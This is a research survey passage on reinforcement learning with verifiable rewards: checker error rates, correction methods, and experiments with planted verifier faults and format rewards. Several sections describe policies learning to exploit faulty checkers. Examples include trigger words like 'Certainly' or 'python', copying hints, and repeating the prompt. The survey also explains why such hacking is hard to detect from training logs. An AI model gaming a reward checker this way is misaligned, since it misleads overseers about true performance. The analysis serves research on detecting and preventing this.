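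Cai and colleagues estimate $\beta$ during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, a small model verifier, and counting how many it accepts. They assume that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer. Their error rates on MATH-500, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, support this assumption. The rule-based checker had no false positives and the 10.4% false negative rate mentioned earlier, while a model verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. These rates give $J$ values of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model verifier, so in theory the rule-based checker is the better source of reward.

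The training results agree. The table gives accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Model verifier | Rule-based, with rejections re-checked | Re-checks plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
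| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The model verifier did worse than the rule-based checker on every model and left the Llama model scoring lower than before training. Random errors with a positive $J$ should not cause that drop.

Cai and colleagues also tested both corrections with errors they added deliberately. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, both performed nearly as well as training on perfect rewards. In a harder test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the false positive rate was 20% for all of them. Uncorrected training lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. The decline is hard to reconcile with the random-error theory, because $J$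 was at least 0.35 for every format.

### Whether the correction is more than a learning rate

Both corrections replace the two possible rewards with two other numbers, and GRPO's normalisation undoes the change. In the opening group, where the checker accepted two of eight responses, the backward correction produces two rewards of 1.29 and six of −0.14, and the forward correction produces weights of 0.2 and −0.8. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns either set into +1.73 and −0.58, the same values the uncorrected rewards give. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, and their implementation therefore avoids dividing by the group's standard deviation.

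Leaving out the division doesn't fully answer the objection, because the backward correction then multiplies the expected update by $1/J$, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate by 43% when $J$ is 0.7. The forward weight differs from the original reward only by a constant, and adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. Cai and colleagues accept that the learning rate can compensate for the scale factor, but argue that the constant still matters in practice because of finite batches, clipping and the penalty for leaving the reference model. The scale also matters because of the penalty, which doesn't grow with the reward and so has less relative influence when the reward signal is larger.

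When the checker rejects all eight responses, ordinary GRPO does nothing, but the forward correction gives each of them −0.8. The update then makes all eight less likely, including any correct answer that the checker missed.

So the gains may come largely from a different update rule and not from knowing the error rates. The forward correction worked about equally well when Cai and colleagues gave it false negative rates between 10% and 30%, when the true rate was 20%. They present this as robustness, but it could also mean that the exact rate hardly mattered. Re-checking rejected answers with TinyV, which repairs rewards, did worse than the plain rule-based checker on three of the four models, although TinyV may also have let in wrong answers. Running the uncorrected reward through the same unnormalised update would help separate the explanations.

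The proofs behind both corrections also require the errors to be random. If errors depend on a response's style, the update contains an extra term, the covariance between the checker's error and the direction in which that response pushes the policy. Knowing the average error rates is not enough to remove this term.

### When the policy moves towards the errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, drop the assumption that checker errors are random. Their checker always gives the same response the same verdict, but the policy can learn to produce more of the wrong responses that the checker accepts. They call these responses hacks, whether or not the model "intends" anything by them.

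Let $p$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is $p$, and the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 60% to 80% while $q$ rises from one sixth to one half, reward goes up by 20 points and correctness falls from 50% to 40%. For idealised training that always climbs the reward, Moya and colleagues prove that correctness falls exactly when

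$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers are accepted.

Two effects determine whether $q$ grows. The first is hack bias: hacks already present earn reward, which reinforces them in proportion to their share of accepted answers. The second is leakage, which depends on how the policy's shared parameters link the probabilities of different responses. A change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make hacks more likely than correct answers, or it may make them less likely. In the smallest case, with one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own parameter, $q$ grows whenever the hack is already more likely than the correct response.

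This seems to contradict the random-error theory. A checker that accepts every correct answer and rejects at least some wrong ones has a positive $J$, so wrong answers should die out. But as the policy replaces wrong answers that the checker rejects with wrong answers that it accepts, the false positive rate rises and $J$ falls, even though the checker hasn't changed.

### What the training record leaves out

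Training logs alone can't show whether the checker is accepting wrong answers. Suppose two training runs use the same checker, starting model and random seed, but all the accepted answers are correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. The rewards depend only on the checker, so both runs produce the same responses, rewards, gradients and final model. An alarm based only on the logs would therefore go off in both runs or in neither.

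Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help much. Moya and colleagues show that for any accepted answer, a method that uses only the record has at least a 50% chance of mislabelling it under some possible assignment of right and wrong. No such method can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Swapping the labels of the correct answers and the hacks leaves the record unchanged but makes a helpful update harmful.

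These results concern worst-case guarantees. A person who reads the response and knows arithmetic can supply information that the record lacks, and so can a second checker with different faults. But the results do limit what can be expected of general-purpose safeguards. A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how far the policy can move, but not in which direction. If the average KL divergence from that model is 0.02, the share of hacks can be at most 10 percentage points higher or lower than the reference model's.

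Audits supply the missing information by showing whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to push the policy away from hacks. That push might also suppress correct answers, because both depend on the same parameters, so they remove the part of it that would change the acceptance rate, which is called projection. Acceptance then grows as before, and all the probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers. The correction still has to be stronger than the reward's pull towards hacks, and the audits have to represent the hacks well enough for the correction to push in the right direction.

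### A checker that reads two digits out of twelve

Moya and colleagues first tested the theory in small simulated choice problems where the checker initially accepted two thirds of responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were hacks, correctness rose along with reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule table. The answer has twelve digits, but the checker tests only the last two. Each prompt includes a hint with the right last pair and at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint is a hack. Supervised training had already shown the model correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning then ran for 20 rounds, or 320 responses, with five random seeds. The table shows the results on test prompts.

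| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO, a quarter audited, no projection | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Before reinforcement learning, the checker accepted about 56% of the model's wrong answers, so $J$ was about 0.44. According to the random-error theory, that is high enough for the model to improve. Instead, almost all of the model's answers became wrong, and by the end of training the checker accepted more than 99% of wrong answers, so $J$ was below 0.01.

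Auditing a quarter of accepted answers kept nearly all the benefit of full auditing, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. Projection mattered less. It helped early on, when correctness after five rounds of full auditing was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it, but the simpler correction finished slightly ahead. The experiment therefore supports collecting correctness labels more strongly than it supports this way of using them.

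The setting also makes hacking easy, because the model had practised copying the hint and every prompt contained it. A policy that has to discover an error in an ordinary mathematics checker starts with a much lower rate of hacking, and hack bias is weak at such low rates.

Moya and colleagues assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer, which is more realistic for a weak set of unit tests than for a typical answer checker. The limits on what can be learned from the record still hold without this assumption, but the guarantee for the audit correction does not. Their audits cover only accepted responses, so they cannot show whether the policy is also becoming less likely to produce correct answers that the checker rejects.

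## Experiments that plant known errors in a checker

Moya and colleagues planted an error in their two-digit checker. They chose a task they could grade perfectly, trained the policy on a grader with one known fault, and measured true accuracy with the correct grader. Other researchers have done the same with random flips, keywords, loose tolerances and wrong reference answers. At first sight, their results conflict on how much error a policy can tolerate.

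### Random flips

A random flip turns a reward of 1 into 0 or a reward of 0 into 1. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped rewards for whole questions, so every wrong response to a flipped question earned 1 and every correct one earned 0. They trained with PPO, an algorithm that compares each response with a learned estimate of its expected reward instead of with other responses to the same question. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when no questions were flipped. With half the questions flipped, the model did not learn, as the theory predicts for $J = 0$.

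The result at 40% is better than the theory suggests. On a flipped question $J$ is −1, so a theory that treats each question separately predicts that the policy will learn wrong answers to 40% of its training questions. The high test score suggests that what the policy learned from the other 60% carried over, possibly because a flipped question spreads its reward over many wrong answers, while correct solutions share methods that also earn reward on other questions. Because the starting score was very low, part of the rise may also have come from learning to put the answer where the checker could extract it.

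Not every model is this tolerant. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although $J$ was 0.4 and should only have slowed it down.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared two ways of flipping the checker's verdicts on programming tasks with unit tests. The best validation reward stayed within 2 points of clean training when verdicts were flipped for whole groups of responses together, at error rates of up to 15%, but flipping them for single responses at a rate of 10% lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

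A 10% flip rate gives $J = 0.8$ whether whole groups or single responses are flipped, so the average signal doesn't explain this gap. The gap more likely comes from groups in which every response is right or every one is wrong. Flipping all the rewards in such a group leaves them equal, so there is still no update. Flipping single responses at a rate of 10% makes the rewards unequal in 57% of such groups of eight. If all eight responses were correct and the checker rejects one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. All-correct groups become more common as the policy improves.

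In a further sweep, Plesner and colleagues varied the false positive and false negative rates separately, from 5% to 50%. The peak reward stayed above 0.84 in 23 of the 25 combinations and fell to 0.781 when both rates were 50%. Each peak is the best of about 26 evaluations in a run, which makes noise look milder than it is, and nearly every combination was run with only one seed. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as advice to favour precision, but Plesner and colleagues warn that the sweep doesn't establish a general preference for precision over recall.

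*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) reports the largest losses. Independent flips lowered its models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. The training used a fixed number of passes through the data and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and it left out GRPO's clipping rule. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so the missing rule probably explains part of the loss. The penalty may explain some of the rest, since it can hold accuracy down even with longer training.

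Differences in the unit that flips, the clipping rule, the penalty, the training budget and the model can together explain much of the disagreement. No single experiment has varied all five, so their separate contributions are unknown.

Random flips may also poorly represent the errors of real checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues reached a best reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. If those scores are on the same scale as those in the sweep, the small verifier did more damage than flipping half of all verdicts.

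### Decimal sums and planted triggers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted checker errors that a policy could learn to trigger or avoid. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637, with problems generated on demand by the Reasoning Gym library. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four responses per question.

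The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct checker | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers if the response contains `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers if the response lacks `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
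| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three types. In a **delay**, true accuracy lags behind that of clean training but ends up near it. In a **plateau**, true accuracy rises and then levels off too low. In a **collapse**, true accuracy eventually falls.

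They class both random errors as delays, which understates the harm to OLMo. When the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model finished 13.5 points below clean training. It also did worse than when the checker accepted half its wrong answers, which fits the prediction that false negatives hurt more once a policy is strong. For Qwen, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

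When the checker rejects responses containing `\[`, the policy can learn to avoid the false negatives. In LaTeX, `\[` opens a displayed equation, and models trained with the correct checker write it often. Suppose a group contains one correct response with `\[`, one correct response without it, and two wrong ones. The faulty checker accepts only the correct response without `\[`, which gets an advantage of +1.73 while the other three get −0.58. The policy writes `\[` less and less until the false negatives disappear, and the checker then gives the same rewards as a correct one.

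This worked even when the checker rejected almost everything. In one experiment, the checker gave no reward to any response that a language-detection program classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the program misclassify the text. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay. But the policy must sometimes produce a correct answer in a form the checker accepts, so this cannot work in a subject where the checker rejects every answer.

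### Why "Certainly" and "python" end differently

A policy can earn full reward by including either keyword, without solving anything. When the models used a keyword, they also adopted a way of answering that went with it, rather than inserting the word into an otherwise unchanged response.

After training with a checker that rewarded the word "Certainly", responses opened with the word and went on to mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every response contained it, nearly all of them received a reward of 1, so the rewards within a group were equal and learning stopped.

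After training on "python", the models wrote Python-like code, which they could not run, and then put an arbitrary number in the box. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054. Rewarding the word reinforced this behavior and made the models less likely to work through the sum.

Some of the rise to the "Certainly" plateau of 64.3% could reflect more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic. The untrained Qwen model scores 20.6% at a sampling temperature of 1 but 53.3% at 0.6, where its output is less random.

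To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage that a correct checker would give. In a group of four with two correct responses, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in both correct responses and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.33, and one that appears in one correct response and both wrong ones has −0.33.

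They tested this measure on three-word phrases. They sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model and kept phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then used about 60 of these phrases as triggers, training OLMo separately on each. Four examples show the pattern.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
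| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage tends to cause a collapse. One such phrase, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. A less common phrase with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear, because early in training the policy gains more from correct answers, which rarely contain it. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and lead to a plateau.

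"Rare" here means about 5%, so the experiment provides little evidence about a trigger that appears once in a thousand responses. The same fault can ruin one model and have no effect on another that never produces the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the checker were correct.

The error rate before training predicted the outcome of training poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the checker that accepts answers near the right one, so that it accepted wrong answers only above the right one or only below it. This checker accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors probably push the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

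In the tolerance experiments with the instruction-tuned model, most tolerances caused a collapse, and even a relative tolerance of 0.0001 caused a plateau. Xin's cascade and AReaL's grader use that same tolerance. On decimal sums it accepts 79.64 for 79.637, so the policy gets little extra reward for getting the last digits right.

Making the fault less reliable helped. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. Using the correct checker on one step in ten meant that most runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required the correct checker on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

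The main results held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run on OLMo3-32B, but they come from one arithmetic task.

### One wrong answer shared by many questions

The answer "Certainly" earns a reward on every question, but many errors in answer checkers are narrower. A wrong reference answer, for example, makes the checker accept one particular wrong answer to one question. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested whether this difference matters.

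Their task has 64 multiplication questions, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. An answer is any two-digit string from 00 to 99, so they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. For each question, the checker accepts the correct product and one wrong string, so its false positive rate is always 1 in 99. They varied only how many questions share the same wrong string. At one extreme each question has its own, and at the other all 64 accept the same one, such as 47.

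Supervised training first taught the model some multiplication and put the designated wrong strings in 3% of the training targets. The model then answered 44.1% of questions correctly, and on an average question 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong. When each question had its own wrong string, reinforcement learning cut that share to 2.5%, and accuracy ended at 97.4%. When all the questions shared one wrong string, the share rose to 16.0%, and accuracy ended at 84.0%.

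The explanation is that all the questions train the same parameters. Let $V$ be the share of the model's answers that the checker accepts. On a question that accepts 47, answering 47 earns $1 - V$ more than average. On a question that rejects it, the same answer earns $V$ less than average. If a share $s$ of the model's 47s fall on questions that accept it, the average push on 47 is

$$s(1-V) - (1-s)V = s - V$$

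If the checker accepts 47 on only one question, $s$ is usually small, and training on the other 63 questions makes the string less likely. If it accepts 47 on every question, $s$ is 1 and nothing makes the string less likely. The false positive rate does not appear in the formula. Since $V$ rises during training, a wrong answer can also become more likely early on and less likely later.

This version assumes that all questions have the same acceptance rate and influence each other equally. Li and colleagues weight each question by how strongly it affects the others, but they measured other effects about as large as this one. The formula therefore suggests a direction but can't forecast the final accuracy.

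In a control experiment, each question had its own copy of the network, and the effect of sharing a wrong string almost vanished. This suggests that shared parameters contribute to the effect. With the same wrong string for all 64 questions, the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy.

The optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and the learning rate strongly affect how far the wrong string spreads. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

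| Training | Each question has its own wrong string | All questions share one |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, standard setting | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, three times the learning rate | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Adam, ten times the learning rate | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO with sampled groups of eight | −10.3 | +66.3 |

The shared string does worse in every row. But the small increase in the first row comes mostly from one of ten seeds, and the median seed ended slightly below its starting level. A strong penalty for moving away from the reference model did not help. When each question had its own wrong string, the penalty stopped training from suppressing those strings and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

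Li and colleagues then compared two repairs to a checker that wrongly accepted one string shared by all questions and a separate string for each question. One repair removed the shared string, and the other removed the 64 separate ones. Each eliminated 64 accepted wrong answers, so the two would score the same in an audit that counts errors. Removing the shared string gave 98.7% accuracy, against 90.9% for the other repair. At three times the learning rate, this 7.8-point gap grew to 38 points. Most of the 7.8-point gap also appeared in a control without shared parameters, so only the 38-point gap is good evidence for the mechanism.

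The model has 101,706 parameters, about 17,000 times fewer than the smaller of Egashira and colleagues' two main models. Its answers are two digits long, so a shared mistake can only be the same wrong string. In a language model, a shared mistake would more often be a habit, such as rounding too early, that produces a different wrong answer each time. Li and colleagues also planted the wrong strings before reinforcement learning, so the policy did not have to discover them. They have not tested the mechanism on a language model.

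### Wrong reference answers

When the reference answer is wrong, an exact-match checker rejects the correct answer (a false negative) and accepts the specific wrong answer that matches the reference (a narrow false positive). Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this error at a realistic scale. They argue against modeling checker error by flipping verdicts at random, because rule-based checkers are deterministic.

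Zhu and Kang began with a dataset in which every reference answer was supposed to be wrong. Rulin Shao and colleagues had built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's supposedly incorrect answers to mathematics questions, and had found that training on it still improved the model. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

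A filter using GPT-5 Pro, Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge removed 16.4% of the dataset because the answers were actually correct, leaving 12,769 questions. Some correct answers may remain. If the true share of correct answers were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more only about 1% of the time. However, a manual check of 100 judgements found no errors in the final round.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong answers. On MATH-500, it scored 9.0 points lower than a model trained on correct answers. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. Some of the AIME and AMC problems appeared after the base model's release, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

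The damage grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. "Destructive" is a strong word for the smaller losses. Even with every reference wrong, the training reward looked healthy, averaging 149% more than with correct references. The wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily repeat them. Using random integers as references did much more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score.

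With half the reference answers wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction with the true error rate supplied. None gave a consistent improvement, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct references. The forward correction assumes random errors, but the errors in these references were not random.

Zhu and Kang also tested naturally occurring errors. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This extends the result to much larger models, although this checker compares the output of database queries instead of extracting a mathematical answer.

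### From planted errors to real checkers

A planted-error experiment changes only the reward, so it can show that an error caused a drop in accuracy, but not how often real checkers contain errors of that kind. Loose tolerances and rejected formats occur in ordinary answer checkers, but Egashira and colleagues based their keyword triggers on a weakness of model verifiers. A checker that reads only the contents of a box will never reward the word "python" elsewhere in the response.

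Finding out whether a checker has a dangerous trigger would require sampling responses from the untrained policy, labelling the accepted ones by a trusted standard, and looking for features the wrong ones share. This could take many samples. If the policy solves 20% of questions and 1% of accepted answers are wrong, 10,240 responses would contain only about 20 accepted wrong answers. A trigger too rare to appear among them could still spread during training.

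## Training experiments that reward the answer format

The most common trigger in an answer checker is the answer marker. If the extractor reads only what follows four hash signs, a correct answer scores 1 with them and 0 without them. The marker is rewarded only when the answer is also correct, whereas "Certainly" could be rewarded on its own.

### Why the marker comes before the mathematics

Suppose a policy writes the marker in a share $m$ of its responses and, independently, answers correctly in a share $c$. The checker accepts only responses that do both, which make up a share $mc$. Writing the marker therefore raises a response's expected reward from 0 to $c$, and answering correctly raises it from 0 to $m$.

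Now treat each of these as a single yes-or-no choice with its own parameter. The gradient on a choice is its worth times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a yes. That gives $m(1-m)c$ for the marker and $c(1-c)m$ for the answer, so the ratio between them is

$$\frac{m(1-m)\,c}{c(1-c)\,m} = \frac{1-m}{1-c}$$

The policy gets the stronger push on whichever it does less often.

*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) provides numbers for this formula. Before training, a strict extractor that requires the four-hash marker found correct GSM8K answers in 11.1% of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's responses. A lenient extractor that uses the last number when the marker is missing found correct answers in 70.8%. If the lenient figure is close to the true accuracy, the model wrote a readable marker about 16% of the time, and the push on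 the marker was almost three times the push on correctness.

The real imbalance is probably larger. The marker is the same few characters for every question, so a success on one question makes it more likely on all of them, whereas solving a new question takes new steps. As $m$ approaches 1, the training pressure to produce the marker fades, and only better answers can raise the reward further. If $m$ is 0, no response earns a reward and the policy learns nothing, which is one reason to ask for the marker in the prompt.

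Chang and colleagues trained four models for 100 steps of GRPO with a reward that required the hash signs. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K, with one seed per model.

| Model | Strict, before | Strict, after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +64.3 | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | +31.3 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | +13.9 | −0.2 |
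| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | +19.8 | +4.1 |

About 93% of the smaller Qwen model's gain under strict grading disappears with the lenient extractor. Two human annotators judged a sample of the responses, and the estimated gain in the model's actual answers based on their labels is 2 to 5 points. The sample was small and the confidence interval runs from −27 to +30, so the labels confirm that the strict gain is inflated but not that the answers improved.

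Much of this gain was possible without training. Rewording the prompt raised the untrained model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%, and adding one worked example raised it to 55.5%.

Chang and colleagues then dropped the marker requirement and rewarded any correct answer, and the small Qwen model's average strict gain fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. When they required `\boxed{}` instead of hash signs, the gain was only 6.9 points, because this model already boxes its answers. SmolLM2, which did not reliably use either marker before training, gained about 30 points with each.

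A model can keep using the rewarded answer format outside the training task. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B followed a request for hash signs in 95.5% of its responses. After training on boxed answers, that rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five seeds and rose by 2.5 in the fifth. Most of the responses that ignored the request used a box. Training on hash-sign answers caused a different error when Chang and colleagues moved a model from GSM8K to MATH-500. In 67 of 500 responses, the model put the right answer in a box and then a wrong one after the hash signs. One such response boxed −50 and ended with `#### 50`, perhaps because GSM8K answers are nearly always positive.

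### Paying for the box alone

In those runs, the marker earned a reward only if the answer was right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave a reward of 1 to any response with something inside a `\boxed{}`, whether or not the answer was right. They compared this reward with others in otherwise identical GRPO runs. The table shows how many points Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 after 300 steps, from a starting score of 49.4%.

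| What earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | +24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip decided) | +21.4 |
| Any non-empty box | +13.8 |

So the format reward recovered a little under half of the gain from true rewards, and the coin flip recovered more. (The wrong answers are the ones that Zhu and Kang later found to include many right ones.)

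The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly with every reward except the random one, but these results did not carry over to other model families. OLMo2-7B stayed roughly flat under the format, random and wrong-answer rewards, and Llama models gained little from them or got worse. Shao and colleagues therefore warn against testing a new reward only on Qwen models.

They attribute most of the Qwen2.5-Math gain to a change in how the model reasons. Before training, the model wrote Python in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After 150 steps of training with the format reward, the model used code on 466 of the 500 test questions. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 78.3% on the 152 questions where it switched from prose to code, which accounts for about three quarters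 of the overall gain at that point.

To test their explanation, Shao and colleagues rewarded a boxed answer only if the response did not contain the word "python", and the gain disappeared. This supports their explanation, but the test also drives the model away from its best method, and the resulting drop in performance could hide a real gain from rewarding boxed answers.

A random reward favours no kind of response on average, so its effect needs a separate explanation. Shao and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's clipping rule, which they argue strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance, depending on the random seed.

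Memorisation could also explain all of these gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retests random and wrong-answer rewards, and attributes unreliable reinforcement learning results to test questions that the model saw in pretraining (data contamination). *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training activates memorised answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, a definition that also covers genuine improvement.

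Shao and colleagues' results include evidence both for and against memorisation. On the AIME 2024 competition, the format, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised accuracy by about 10 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models, rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The smaller changes on newer questions fit memorisation. But the model also keeps its accuracy when someone changes the numbers in a familiar question, which recalled answers can't explain.

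### Low starting scores

A large gain may also mean that the starting score was too low. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 63.6% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 49.4% before training and about 63% after 300 steps with the format reward. The two groups used different prompts and evaluation settings, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the format reward mostly produced accuracy that a better prompt would have produced without training. Shao and colleagues also found that even meaningless filler text in the prompt could raise the untrained model's score a good deal.

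The same caution applies to a well-known result from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single question, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached with 1,209 questions. Nearly every question they tried this way raised the score by 30 points or more.

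One of the questions that worked well even has an imprecise reference answer. It asks for a wind speed equal to the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the stored answer is 12.8. The untrained model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so a checker that compares these numbers exactly would have rejected the more accurate answer about nine times as often as it accepted 12.8.

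Training on one question can teach a model an answer format, though not much mathematics. Wang and colleagues write that for some questions the gain may come mainly from correcting the untrained model's format, and that format accounts for a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a study that applies a second answer extractor to the outputs of released models, reports that a format reward alone recovers most of the one-question gain.

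Learning the answer format probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The model solved its single training question almost every time within 100 steps, but test scores kept rising for over a thousand more, by an average of 3.4 points with one question and 9.9 with another. A change in how the model solves problems may explain part of the total gain, as it did for the 7B model. Shao and colleagues raised the same 1.5B model's score from 36.2% to 60.4% without training, by making every response begin "Let's solve this using Python."

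Most of what a model carries from one dataset to another may also be format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into recognisable features, to follow models through training. By Lyu's account, training mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as the delimiters around an answer. Strict accuracy rose far more than lenient accuracy, and most of what transferred from GSM8K to MATH-500 was format.

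### Format rewards that lowered accuracy

A small, informal experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had the opposite result. The experimenter trained the model on 100 GSM8K questions and rewarded it only for wrapping an answer in answer tags. The share of responses with the tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000. Accuracy, judged by the last number in each response, fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

Most of the loss in accuracy had occurred by step 20, when the model used the tags 97% of the time and its accuracy was 0.060. Soon afterwards, nearly every response earned the same reward, so GRPO could not restore the accuracy. When the reward was weighted 70% for accuracy and 30% for format, both accuracy and tag use improved.

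The experimenter also compared three extractors. A language model identified the final answer in each of 500 responses, and the experimenter checked how well each extractor's verdicts matched the language model's. The experimenter then used each extractor as the reward in a separate training run. The last column shows accuracy on 50 test questions after training, as judged by the language model. Before training, accuracy was 0.46.

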